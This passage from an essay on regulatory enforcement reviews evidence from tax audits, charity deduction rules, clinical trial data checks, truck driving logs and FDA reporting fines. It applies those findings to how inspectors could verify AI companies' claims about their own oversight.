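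In April 2008, about a month before the filing deadline, the agency sent letters to some of the employees in both halves of the experiment, chosen at random. It told one third of all the employees that it would audit their return and another third that there was a 50% chance of an audit. The rest received no letter. The agency left out the self-employed because including them would have been too hard to administer. Danish taxpayers receive a return that the agency has already filled in with third-party information, so the researchers could see who changed it after getting a letter.

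Among employees who received no letter, 13.4% changed the net income on their return, up or down. A letter giving a 50% chance of an audit added 1.04 percentage points to the share who raised their reported income, and a letter saying an audit was certain added a further 0.95 points. The second letter therefore had about twice the effect of the first, which fits the standard economic model. Neither letter clearly affected how many people lowered their reported income.

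These effects are small. The certainty of an audit led about two more employees in every hundred to declare extra income. Most employees had little unreported income to declare, because their employers had already reported their wages, and the letters did not go to the self-employed people who had the most opportunity to cheat. The researchers measured only how many people made corrections, because the amounts varied too much to estimate reliably.

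Kleven and colleagues suggest that the letters had less effect on people the agency had audited the year before, because the audit had already made them more careful. The results support this for corrections in general. But the letters were about equally effective at getting people to raise their reported income, adding 1.49 points among those the agency had audited and 1.54 among the rest.

### Minnesota's letters and its high earners

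Minnesota had tried a similar letter thirteen years earlier. In January 1995 its Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers to say it would examine their next state and federal tax returns. If it found irregularities, it might examine earlier years too. The letters upset enough people that the St. Paul newspaper covered them, and the coverage may have made the threat more credible.

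In *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*, a report for the department, Coleman (1996) found that letter recipients with incomes up to $100,000 increased their state tax payments by $87 more than similar taxpayers who got no letter, a rise of about 6%. The department had deliberately included extra people with low incomes or business income. After Coleman adjusted for this, the increase was $41 and no longer statistically significant, meaning it could plausibly have arisen by chance. A more precise measure based on the balance due still showed a clear effect.

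As in Denmark, the effect depended on people's opportunity to evade. Among people in this income range who had business or farm income and paid tax in instalments, the letter raised tax payments by $186, compared with $36 for the others. In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod also found a much stronger effect among people with more opportunity to evade.

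High earners may have reacted in the opposite way. An earlier paper by the same researchers, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod's *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), concluded that high earners' reported income "fell sharply" compared with that of similar people who received no letter. The evidence is shaky. Coleman found an average drop of $1,945, but the standard error was almost $30,000, far too large to show whether reported income rose or fell. A second test, which a few extreme incomes could not distort, found a modest negative effect. Some high earners also declared more after getting the letter. According to Kleven and colleagues, the drop in the later published study was not statistically significant.

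Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that some taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. A wealthy person who expects to bargain with an examiner might start with a low figure to leave room for concessions, so the prospect of an audit could make the first version of a record less honest. This matters for AI because wealthy people with professional advisers resemble a large company more closely than other taxpayers do.

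### Responding to the figure or to the reminder

A letter that tells people their chance of being audited also reminds them that audits exist. Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2019), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, tried to separate the effect of the stated chance from the effect of the reminder in an experiment with about 20,000 small and medium-sized firms in Uruguay. In 2015 the national tax agency sent each firm one of four letters by certified mail. One letter contained only general text, and the other three added a message to that text. The researchers compared the value added tax (VAT) paid by firms that received an added message with the VAT paid by firms that received only the general text.

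| Added message | Effect on VAT paid in the first year | Effect in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of an audit within three years, and the usual penalty | +7.0% | About half as large, and not statistically significant |
| Evading taxes doubles the chance of an audit | +7.1% | About half as large |
| Public services that the country could afford if people evaded less | +5.1% | Close to zero |

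The figures in the first of these messages varied at random. For each firm, the researchers drew a sample of 50 similar firms and calculated how often the agency had audited them and how much it had charged those it caught. Because the samples were small, similar firms could receive different figures, each accurate for its own sample. The stated chance of an audit ranged from 2% to 25%.

Firms whose letters stated a higher chance of an audit did not pay more than those whose letters stated a lower one, although they would be expected to if they weighed up the odds. For each extra percentage point in the stated chance, VAT payments fell by 0.06%, which is effectively no change. The researchers' preferred version of the standard model predicted a rise of about 4.5%.

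This is strong evidence against the model's prediction, but weaker evidence that the figure made no difference. The results rule out a rise of more than about 0.41% per percentage point. Over the range from 2% to 25%, that still allows an increase of about 9%, which is larger than the effect of the letter itself.

In a separate test, the agency wrote to about 4,600 firms it considered high-risk. It told half of them they had a 25% chance of an audit in the following year and the other half a 50% chance, and it committed to auditing them at those rates. Bergolo and colleagues describe the difference in payments as small and statistically insignificant. Their estimate works out at about 5% more VAT from the firms facing the higher chance, so a moderate effect remains possible.

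A survey nine months later gave another reason to doubt that firms were weighing the odds of an audit. Firms that had received no information about audits put their chance of being audited within three years at 41% on average, but the real chance was about 12%. Firms that had received the figures gave a lower average estimate of 35%. Under the standard model, these firms should have evaded more, yet they paid more tax. Bergolo and colleagues think that the mention of an audit frightened owners into paying, whatever the odds. They acknowledge that firms may have expected fewer audits because they had started to pay more honestly.

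I think the Danish and Uruguayan results are compatible. A certain audit may feel quite different from a possible one, while a 5% chance and a 20% chance may both feel like "it could happen". The experiments also measured different things, since the Danish researchers counted people who made corrections and the Uruguayan researchers measured money.

Firms seem to notice differences in audit risk when those differences come from a rule they deal with every year. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, studied more than 26 million tax files from small Italian firms and self-employed people. The Italian tax agency gave these taxpayers software that calculated how much revenue the agency expected from a business like theirs. Anyone who declared at least that amount was exempt from one type of audit, and many declared almost exactly that amount.

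From 2011, the agency gradually extended this protection and promised to pay more attention to businesses that declared less than expected. Businesses below the threshold then raised the amounts they declared towards it, while those above it lowered theirs. Average reported profits in the affected sectors rose by 16.2% over six years, so the policy worked overall, but some businesses learned from it that they could safely declare less. AI companies can similarly read in California's SB 53 which incidents they have to report to the state.

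Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2021), in *Does perceived risk of future audits explain the behavioral effects of tax enforcement?*, summarise a meta-analysis by Antinyan and Asatryan of 40 studies that tested letters and reminders to taxpayers. Messages about enforcement seemed to improve compliance, while other kinds, such as moral appeals, did not. However, larger studies tended to find smaller effects, and results that narrowly reached statistical significance appeared more often than results that narrowly missed it. Both patterns suggest that researchers report their successes selectively, so the real effect of a typical letter is probably smaller than the published average.

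### The size of the penalty

The Uruguayan study also used its letters to test whether firms respond to larger penalties. Each letter gave a typical penalty based on a sample of 50 firms, and this figure ranged from 15% to 68% of the unpaid tax depending on the sample. Again, firms told of a high penalty paid no more than firms told of a low one. Bergolo and colleagues could rule out a rise in payments of more than about 0.2% per percentage point of penalty, whereas their preferred model predicted 3.4%.

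The letters, however, changed only what firms read about penalties, not the penalties themselves. In the survey, firms that had received no information already guessed 30.5% on average, almost exactly the true figure of 30.6%. Firms might respond differently if a government doubled its penalties and consistently collected them.

Laboratory experiments can change the actual penalty. Participants, usually students, receive income, decide how much to declare and sometimes face an audit. According to Kleven and colleagues, higher penalties consistently increase compliance in these games, but the effect is quite small when researchers set penalties and audit rates at realistic levels. The tax at stake is also small, typically less than $10.

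Audits can improve later reporting without heavy fines, as they did in Denmark and Norway. Danish inspectors rarely impose such fines because it is hard to distinguish fraud from an honest mistake. Most people they catch only pay the tax they owed, with interest if they delay. In one Norwegian sample that Kotsadam and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of audited taxpayers received a penalty.

The tax experiments provide much better evidence for audits than for larger penalties, so they give little support to Becker's cheap combination of rare inspections and enormous fines. They don't show that penalties are unimportant.

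### How long the effect of an audit lasts

The Danish audits still had an effect a year later, while the effect of the Uruguayan letters had faded by the second year. A Norwegian experiment compared audits and letters directly. In 2018 the tax agency identified about 15,000 people whose self-reported deductions looked especially suspicious and randomly divided them into three groups. It audited one group, treated another as usual, and sent the third a letter suggesting that they check their deductions. In the letter, the agency mentioned that six in ten people in their situation made mistakes, but it did not threaten an audit.

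Auditors corrected the deductions of 65% of the people in the first group. Kotsadam and colleagues found that a year later, this group claimed 29% less in self-reported deductions than the people the agency had treated as usual. The group that received the letter claimed about 11% less.

The researchers then asked participants how likely they thought another audit was. People in the audit group thought it somewhat more likely than the others did, but the difference was too small to explain the change in their deductions. The letter did not change people's answers, even though it had improved their tax returns. Kotsadam and colleagues concluded that people had mainly learned the rules. Their conclusion challenges the Danish researchers' view that audits work by making people expect to get caught. It also suggests that inspections could correct some false oversight claims without any penalty.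 For example, an engineer might write "monitored" without knowing that the company's framework requires someone to read the alerts.

A later version of the study, Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues' *Comparing compliance effects and costs of hard and soft tax enforcement* (2024), calculated that an audit cost about five times as much as a letter and reduced deductions about five times as much. The experiment can't show what happened after the first year, because the agency's lawyers insisted on treating everyone equally and it later audited the other two groups as well. The researchers cite four studies, besides the Danish one, that found lasting improvements after audits.

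Compliance can also fall after an audit. In some laboratory experiments, people who have just been audited assume another audit is unlikely to follow soon. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after the idea that a shell won't land in the same place twice. People may also discover that the penalty is small, or that the auditor missed what they had hidden.

In a laboratory experiment, Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* tested whether people's honesty after an audit depends on how much undeclared income the audit detected. Effective audits made people more honest afterwards, and ineffective ones made them less honest.

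The Danish and Norwegian experiments were poorly suited to detecting this problem. In both countries, the agency contacted people only if an inspector suspected an error or needed more documents, so people whose evasion went unnoticed often would not have known they had been audited. An AI company would usually know, because inspectors would need access to its records and staff. If the inspectors accepted a false log, the company would learn that it could safely write another.

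### What carries over to AI companies

Of the AI rules described earlier, Illinois's yearly audit is most like the Danish letters telling people they were certain to be audited, and the tax evidence suggests that it should make companies' records somewhat more accurate. But the Danish letters arrived after the tax year had ended, when people could still declare missing income. A company that learns in December that it will be inspected can admit that nobody monitored its system in June, but it can't go back and do the monitoring. An inspection can affect the oversight itself only if the company already expects one in June.

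Tax agencies audit people without waiting for harm to occur. The Danish agency normally audits 4.2% of individual taxpayers each year. In the earlier example of a reactive audit, a company that skipped oversight had only a 1% chance of inspection. With so few inspections, companies would have little experience to learn from.

A tax audit also recovers the unpaid tax, so a person caught evading $1,000 has to pay the $1,000 even if there is no fine. Denmark can therefore manage with few fines. Skipping AI oversight creates no such debt, and a company keeps whatever it saved unless somebody imposes a penalty, so I doubt California could rely on so few.

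Tax law defines what people owe, so an auditor can usually compare a return with a correct figure. But under SB 53, a company writes its own safety framework, and the law does not specify how many alerts someone must read before the company can claim "continuous monitoring". A well-advised company could argue about what that phrase means, much as Blumenthal and colleagues think some wealthy taxpayers bargain with auditors.

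Few of the people and firms in these experiments resemble a frontier developer. Bergolo and colleagues left out the largest taxpayers, partly because a letter might not reach the people who make decisions about tax. The owners of the smaller firms overestimated their chance of an audit more than threefold, which may help explain why a simple reminder worried them. A large AI company may be less likely to make that mistake, because its lawyers can find out how often the state has inspected any company's logs.

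There are also so few large developers that they would probably all hear if one were inspected. If the inspector missed a false record, the others could draw the same conclusion as the participants in Kasper and Alm's experiment who had ineffective audits.

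## What changes when a record can be checked against another source

An inspection can make records more honest only if inspectors recognise a false record when they open it. The earlier calculation assumed that they would do so 30% of the time, but the actual rate depends heavily on what else they can compare the record with. Danish taxpayers hid a much larger share of the income that only they reported than of the income that employers and banks also reported, but business takings and wages differ in many other ways. A French reform offers a cleaner comparison because it changed the evidence people had to send without changing the tax deduction itself.

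### Charity receipts in France

Until 1982, French taxpayers who deducted gifts to charity from their taxable income wrote the amount on their tax return and kept the charities' receipts in case of an audit. From 1983, they had to attach the receipts or lose the deduction. Charities had been issuing standard receipts since the early 1970s, so taxpayers only had to send in a document they should already have had.

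Fack and Landais (2015), in *The Effect of Tax Enforcement on Tax Elasticities*, found that reported gifts fell by about 75% in a single year, from roughly 0.4% of total income to 0.1%. By 2000, they had barely recovered to half their 1982 level. In samples of individual returns, about 20% of taxpayers claimed a gift before the reform and 9% afterwards.

Fack and Landais argue that many of the claims made before 1983 were false or inflated. The fall in claims that year could also mean that people gave less, or that honest donors stopped bothering to claim. To check whether giving had fallen, Fack and Landais looked at the accounts of the Fondation de France, which collects money for many smaller charities. Donations to it roughly doubled between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s, with no dip in 1983. This is only one organisation, and in 1979 it received just 7% of the gifts to foundations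 that taxpayers reported, but it is hard to see why donors would have abandoned most other charities in the same year that the paperwork changed.

It is harder to rule out that honest donors stopped claiming. Some will have lost their receipts or decided that a small deduction wasn't worth the trouble. But if trouble were the main reason, small claims should have become rarer. Instead, among the people who still claimed, small gifts became more common and large ones less common.

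Surveys between 2000 and 2004 found that donors reported about 80% of their gifts to the tax office. After adjusting for the unreported 20%, Fack and Landais estimated that about 60% of the money claimed before 1983 was false. In a more cautious calculation, they assumed that actual giving did not grow between 1984 and 2000, and that reported gifts rose only because more donors sent in their receipts. That reduced the estimate to 37.5%.

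People's responses to tax rates also suggest cheating. A deduction saves more money for someone with a higher tax rate, so each franc given costs that person less. Before the reform, people whose after-tax cost of giving was 10% lower reported about 17% more in gifts. Afterwards, they reported only about 3% more. If honest donors had stopped claiming, those who saved the least tax would have stopped first, and reported gifts would have become more sensitive to tax rates. For one class of charity, the deduction was limited to 1% of income, and before 1983 unusually many claims were almost exactly at that limit. After the reform, this cluster shrank by more than four-fifths.

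The old rule is the part of this history most like the AI laws. Taxpayers had to keep a document from an outsider, and an auditor who asked for it could easily have exposed a false claim. The probability of detection was therefore high, yet at least a third of the money claimed was probably false. Under California's SB 53, companies similarly keep the unredacted versions of their published documents and need not send them to anyone.

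Under the new rule, the tax office received the evidence with every claim. Honesty also became less dependent on penalties, because the office rejected any claim that lacked a receipt and didn't have to prove that the taxpayer had lied. A regulator could copy this only where a company needs something from the regulator, such as permission to sell a system.

### Asking for detail without asking for proof

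For many oversight claims, no outsider holds a record that could confirm them, the way a charity's receipt can confirm a donation. An inspector can ask the company for more detail about what it did, but a company willing to invent the claim might also invent the details.

Tazhitdinova (2017), in *Reducing Evasion Through Self-Reporting*, studied what happened when the American tax agency stopped asking some taxpayers for such details. Americans can deduct gifts of goods, such as clothes and household items, as well as cash. Before 1985, anyone who claimed a gift of goods had to attach a statement describing what they had given, to whom, when, and how they had valued it. From 1985, only people claiming more than $500 had to give these details, on a separate form. Both rules required people to keep records but not to attach receipts.

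After the change, more people claimed gifts of up to $500, with a spike just below the limit, and fewer people claimed larger ones. The spike alone doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because an honest person who had given away $550 worth of goods might claim only $500 to avoid the form. Tazhitdinova separated the two explanations in three steps:

1. The rules for claims above $500 had barely changed, so the fall in those claims shows how much people disliked the form. On average, they would give up $40 to $51 to avoid it, or about twice that if they still gave the goods and merely claimed less.
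2. The old statement asked for much the same information. Assuming that people disliked it equally, Tazhitdinova estimated how many honest donors had previously claimed nothing because of it.
3. Tazhitdinova treated the remaining increase in claims as false.

The more cautious estimate is that false claims made up 21% of the increase in 1985 and 48% in 1986. Many people probably learned of the change only when they filled in their 1985 returns, after making that year's gifts. A second method gave a share of 61% to 65%.

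These percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can check directly, including that each person who cheated had given goods worth $100. The first method also predicted far more small honest claims than people made, so it probably attributes too much of the increase to honest donors and too little to cheating. Tazhitdinova therefore treats its results as a lower bound on cheating.

This is the best evidence so far that documentation can deter false claims even when nobody routinely verifies it. But the statements were partly checkable, because a person who names a charity and a date gives an auditor something to follow up. Some people may also have feared that filing the form would attract an audit. Inventing a specific gift may also feel more like lying than rounding up a total does, which would fit Abeler and colleagues' finding that people want to be honest and to appear honest.

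Even under the looser rule, most people did not cheat. Tax officials could hardly disprove a $500 claim for clothes left at an unattended collection point, yet ten years later fewer than 45% of taxpayers who itemised their deductions claimed any gift of goods.

Tazhitdinova also criticises the French study because it could not separate false claims from honest claims that people stopped making to avoid the effort. If Americans would give up $40 to avoid a short form, some French donors probably did stop claiming genuine gifts. But Fack and Landais's lower estimate allows for many donors like this, and the effort of attaching receipts would not explain why so many earlier claims were exactly at the limit.

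An AI regulator could similarly require a company to state who watched which systems, between what hours, and how many alerts they opened, instead of accepting "monitoring was in place". An engineer who did the work could answer quickly, but someone inventing the answer would have to make it agree with the staff rota, the login records and the memories of the people named.

### Moving the false statement elsewhere

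When one item becomes easier to check, a dishonest company may move its false statement to another item that can't be checked. This is called displacement, and tax records from Ecuador contain an unusually clear example.

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported less revenue than it had estimated from other records, such as exports, card payments and customers' purchases. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied how the firms responded in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017).

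Only 11% to 19% of the firms that were notified filed a corrected return, depending on the year of the return. Some never received the email, but the authority also lacked a credible threat. Under Ecuadorian law, it could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which was too expensive to do for everyone. Most firms apparently decided that they could ignore the discrepancies the authority had found.

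Among firms that corrected their revenue, the size of the correction depended heavily on what the authority told them. In two of the three rounds, the notice stated how much revenue the authority had found. Firms that raised their reported revenue in those rounds added 93 cents for each dollar of the gap, and more than a third of those filing corrections matched the authority's figure exactly. In the other round, the notice stated only that the reported revenue was too low. Firms then added 36 cents per dollar, and 6% matched the figure exactly. Many firms seem to have corrected only what they thought the authority could see. An AI inspector who tells a company exactly which missing alerts have been found may likewise find that the company admits only to those.

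Ecuadorian firms pay tax on profit, and for each extra dollar of revenue they reported, they also reported 96 cents of extra costs. The average firm that filed a correction added about $86,000 in revenue and $80,000 in costs, and paid only $1,851 more in tax. Firms were more likely to add hard-to-verify administrative costs, such as legal and consulting fees, than production costs, and they changed "Other Administrative Costs" most often.

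Carrillo and colleagues doubt that most of the changes came from firms that had honestly forgotten both the sales and the costs of making them, though some may have. More than a quarter of the firms that received notices had originally reported no revenue, which is hard to do by accident. If firms had forgotten a genuine part of their business, its profit margin should also have resembled the margin they had already reported, but the two were unrelated. Some of the added costs may still have been real, because a firm that hides revenue may also leave out genuine costs to look like a small business with a normal profit, which attracts less attention. Carrillo and colleagues conclude only that at least some of the new costs were probably false.

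Taxpayers in France had less room to shift their cheating elsewhere. Fack and Landais note that the French tax code offered few other deductions at the time, and taxpayers do not seem to have found an equally easy replacement. Before the reform, people who earned only wages adjusted their claimed gifts to their tax rate more than people with self-reported income did, perhaps because those with self-reported income had other ways to cheat.

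An AI company's oversight record resembles the Ecuadorian return more than the French deduction because it contains many items that nobody outside the company can check. Suppose an auditor can confirm from a cloud provider's bills that a monitoring tool ran all year. The company can no longer overstate how long the tool ran, but it can still falsely claim that senior staff carefully reviewed every serious alert. An auditor who checks only the bills might trust the whole record more than it deserves.

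### Checking a summary against the data beneath it

Inspectors can sometimes expose a false summary without an outside source by asking for the detailed records it is supposed to summarise. When researchers submit a clinical trial to a medical journal, they usually send a paper containing averages and percentages, and the editor rarely sees the measurements for each patient.

Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. For some trials, Carlisle, one of the journal's editors, also obtained a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were serious enough that a journal would probably have retracted the paper after publication.

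| Trials | Number | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data supplied | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| No patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Submitted before the policy change in March 2019 | 314 | 12 (4%) | 8 (3%) |
| Submitted after the policy change | 212 | 61 (29%) | 35 (17%) |

The difference between 44% and 2% exaggerates how much the spreadsheets helped, because Carlisle at first asked for patient data mainly when a trial already looked suspicious. In 2019, the journal began routinely requesting it from researchers in the seven countries that submitted the most papers. It is fairer to compare all the trials submitted before that change with all those submitted after it. The share in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% to 29%. The true rate of false data is unlikely to have risen that much when the policy changed, so the journal had probably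 been missing most of it.

The spreadsheets helped because they gave Carlisle many more chances to spot a mistake by the person inventing the data. A typical paper reported about ten figures describing the patients at the start of the trial, whereas the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle coloured repeated values, looked for recurring sequences and compared the final digits of the measurements. In one spreadsheet of 536 rows, Carlisle found copied blocks only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. In another trial, Carlisle noticed repeated sequences only at the paper's fourth revision. The researchers said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

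Statistical checks on the published starting averages would have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data, because those averages did not look unusual enough to trigger an investigation under the threshold that Carlisle considered.

In the earlier formula, the sanction needed for deterrence is inversely proportional to the probability of detection. If asking for detailed records raised that probability from 10% to 70%, the sanction needed in the example would fall from $5 billion to about $714 million. This holds only if inspectors do not also wrongly condemn honest records more often, and we cannot tell from Carlisle's study whether they would. Carlisle admits that the classifications are one person's opinion and that some were influenced by distrust of researchers who had submitted false data before. Carlisle also counted incorrect calculations as false data, though these may have been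 honest mistakes.

Researchers could also take a rejected trial elsewhere. Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data were later published, only three of them in *Anaesthesia*. The journal published two of those three after the researchers corrected what it considered minor, unintentional errors. AI companies may be able to do something similar under the Illinois law, because they can choose their own auditor and may prefer one that asks for less.

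*Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports a later study of how researchers responded when *Anaesthesia* asked for the patient data and statistical code from 68 trials. Most (87%) supplied the data. In six cases (9%), the researchers told the journal that they had found errors in their own papers, although the editors had not pointed any out. One other group withdrew its paper without sending the data. The study had no comparison group, so some of these researchers might have found their errors anyway, but it suggests that a request for underlying records can improve a summary before an inspector reads anything.

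### What a public promise makes checkable

Before a trial begins, researchers usually record their plans in a public registry. The registry stores the date and the outcomes they intend to measure, such as pain after surgery or deaths within a year. Readers can later compare this entry with the published paper.

The comparison matters because researchers can mislead readers without inventing any data. Suppose they test a useless treatment on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of appearing to show an effect. The chance that at least one will do so is 64%. If they report only that outcome, the treatment will look effective.

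Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked trials in five leading medical journals for this kind of outcome switching. They wrote a correction letter about each of the 58 misreported trials as it was published. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that, across the project's 67 trials, researchers left out 354 outcomes they had promised to report and added 357 new ones without telling readers, an average of more than five of each per trial.

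Some changes to a trial's outcomes are reasonable, such as when researchers discover that a test is unreliable or that too few patients return for a later appointment. Researchers can still change the plan after registering it, but anyone who checks the registration can see an unexplained change. The five journals had all endorsed a reporting standard designed to prevent such problems, but they published the papers anyway. Goldacre and colleagues found the discrepancies by comparing public documents. Outsiders can also use the public record to see when a trial's results are late or missing.

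A registry entry is very little help in judging whether the reported measurements are real. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the trials that *Anaesthesia* had received from March 2019. They classed 35 as problematic, with flaws that would have justified retraction. Researchers had registered 94% of these trials in advance, and 93% of the others. No trial came under suspicion solely because it differed from its protocol.

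All 35 problematic trials had patient data available, partly because the editors had little chance of exposing a trial without it. They may therefore have missed others. The problematic trials also had fewer authors on average, and none involved more than one hospital or research centre. This fits the idea that a false record is harder to maintain when more people have to cooperate, although fewer authors could also mean less help catching mistakes.

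Registered plans were often too vague to check. Bramley and colleagues found that 12 of the 209 trials had registered an analysis plan detailed enough to compare with the paper, and 11 of those plans matched it. Researchers who promise only to "measure pain" can still choose the scale, the time and the statistical test after seeing the results. The main outcome matched the registered one in 79% of the trials, but the full list of secondary outcomes matched in only 48%.

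Readers can check the safety frameworks that AI companies publish under SB 53 against the companies' later reports. If a company promises in January to run twelve tests before releasing a model and reports only nine in June, anyone can see that three are missing. If the framework promised only "appropriate testing", readers couldn't tell whether any were missing. Anyone who saved the January framework can also see whether the company later removed the promise. But readers can't tell from either document whether the company ran the nine tests or reported their results accurately.

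### Electronic driving logs

A record can become more accurate without making the activity it describes any safer. American truck drivers may drive for up to 11 hours in a 14-hour workday and must then take at least 10 hours off, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). The rule is meant to reduce crashes caused by fatigue. For decades, drivers recorded their hours in paper logs, which they could easily alter.

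In December 2017, a federal mandate replaced most paper logs in trucking with electronic devices that connect to the engine and record driving time automatically. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, officials enforced the mandate lightly until April 1, 2018. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

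In EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019), Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller reported that the most serious violations of the hours rule fell by about 36% soon after the mandate began, and by more than 50% once officials enforced it strictly. If drivers had kept working the same hours, a log that was harder to falsify should have exposed more violations. The fall therefore suggests that many drivers actually changed the hours they worked.

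Crashes did not fall in the same way. FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* reported that researchers combined millions of driver inspections with all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They found no decrease in accidents among small carriers and independent drivers, the groups the mandate affected most. Compared with large carriers, these groups had more accidents after the mandate and committed more unsafe driving offences, including speeding. Scott attributed this to drivers trying to cover the same distance in less time because they could no longer hide extra hours.

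The data cover only about six months of strict enforcement, a short period for judging crashes, and small carriers may have differed from large ones in other ways that year. An earlier government study had the opposite result on crashes, finding that trucks with electronic logs had an 11.7% lower crash rate than trucks without them, as well as a 53% lower rate of driving-hours violations, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. But that study covered only 11 carriers, most of them large, and took place before the mandate, so the companies that chose to install the devices early may have been more careful to begin with. Both studies found that electronic logs improve compliance with the hours rule, but their crash results differ, and the later study is better evidence of what happens when a government forces reluctant drivers to use the devices.

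Driving hours are only a rough measure of fatigue, and fatigued drivers are involved in at most 20% of bus and large truck crashes, according to an estimate that the Congressional Research Service cites. Even a perfect log could therefore address only part of the danger. A tamper-evident log of AI monitoring could have the same limitation. Suppose the law required staff to watch a company's AI agents for eight hours a day, and inspectors could verify those hours from login records. The company could comply and still cut its costs by giving each employee four times as many agents to watch. The logged hours would be genuine, but employees would have a quarter of the time to notice a dangerous action by any one agent.

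## Penalties that exist in law but are seldom used, as with clinical trial results

Truck drivers' electronic logs worked best once officials enforced the hours rule strictly. In American clinical trials, by contrast, officials rarely punish violations of the reporting rule. The law requires many researchers to post their results on a public website by a fixed date, and anyone can see who has missed it. The maximum fine is more than $10,000 a day, but the government does not seem to have ever collected one.

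### Who must post results, and what happens if they don't

Companies and researchers often don't report trials that fail, which makes treatments look better than they are. Congress tried to prevent this with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which requires sponsors to submit the main results of certain trials to ClinicalTrials.gov, the National Library of Medicine's public registry. A sponsor is the company, university or agency that starts a trial and takes responsibility for it. The sponsor can hand the duty to report results to the lead researcher, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains.

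For years, people disagreed about which trials the Act covered. A federal rule issued in 2016 and in force since January 2017 made this much clearer. The duty applies to trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but not to phase 1 trials, which are small early tests of a drug, or to feasibility studies of devices.

Results are due one year after researchers take the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. According to Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, the deadline applies even if the FDA never approves the product. Some sponsors can get more time, for example if the FDA has not yet approved the product.

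When results are missing, the FDA can take three steps:

1. It sends the sponsor a letter called a pre-notice and checks the registry again 30 days after the sponsor receives it.
2. If the sponsor is still breaking the law, the FDA issues a public Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days.
3. After that, the FDA can seek a fine for each further day.

In 2020 guidance, the FDA said it "generally intends" to seek a fine if a sponsor does nothing after a notice, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The maximum was originally $10,000 a day and has risen with inflation to $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of American academic centres. A year at that rate comes to about $5.4 million for a single trial, more than five times California's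 ceiling for one violation of SB 53. If preparing the results took $20,000 worth of staff time, a one in 250 chance of a year's fine would be enough to make posting them cheaper.

Missing results are easy to detect. The registry shows when each trial finished and whether it has results, so a computer can compile a list of overdue trials in minutes. In the earlier formula, the audit probability and the detection probability would both be close to one. But under that formula, a company also suffers the sanction whenever an inspector finds a violation. With clinical trials, the FDA must first decide to act, and it rarely does.

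### Compliance since 2007

Few sponsors met the deadline in the Act's early years. Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, used an algorithm to find trials that the Act very probably covered. The medical news site MDedge reported that they found 13,327 that ended between 2008 and 2012. Sponsors had posted results within a year for 13.4% of these trials, and at any time during the study period for 38.3%.

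DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, point out that the registry did not yet contain all the information needed to tell which trials the Act covered. Anderson's team therefore included some exempt trials, and the true compliance rates were probably higher than those it reported.

DeVito and colleagues could use the clearer criteria in the 2016 rule. On September 16, 2019, they downloaded the whole registry, which held about 316,000 trials, and found 4,209 with results due. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 40.9% of these and at some point for 63.8%. They also compared monthly copies of the registry going back to March 2018 and found that the share of trials meeting the deadline had stopped rising in July 2018.

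*Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) cited later estimates that almost 3,000 trials, more than 30% of those that took their last main measurement between January 2017 and January 2021, had no reported results. In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of the studies its rules very probably covered had no reported results.

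| Source | Trials counted | Results on time | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Ended 2008–2012 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues | Results due by September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| Ramachandran and colleagues | Main measurements ended January 2017 to January 2021 | About 40% | Less than 70% |
| FDA | Results overdue in 2026 | Not given | 70.4% |

The four counts cover different sets of trials, so small differences between them mean little. The large rise between the first two comes partly from better counting, but some of it is probably real. George Tidmarsh, then director of the FDA's drug centre, co-wrote a study that found higher reporting rates after the 2016 rule took effect, particularly for trials with federal funding. Tidmarsh adds in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that many sponsors still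 did not comply. Nobody was paying fines before or after the rule, so reporting may have improved because sponsors understood their duty better.

Since 2019, the share of trials without results has fallen only from about 36% to about 30%. Even this may exaggerate the improvement, because many of the trials were older by 2026 and their sponsors had more time to post results.

Sponsors are also slow to post results for drugs that succeed. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024. The results took more than a year to appear on average, although some studies may have been exempt from the deadline.

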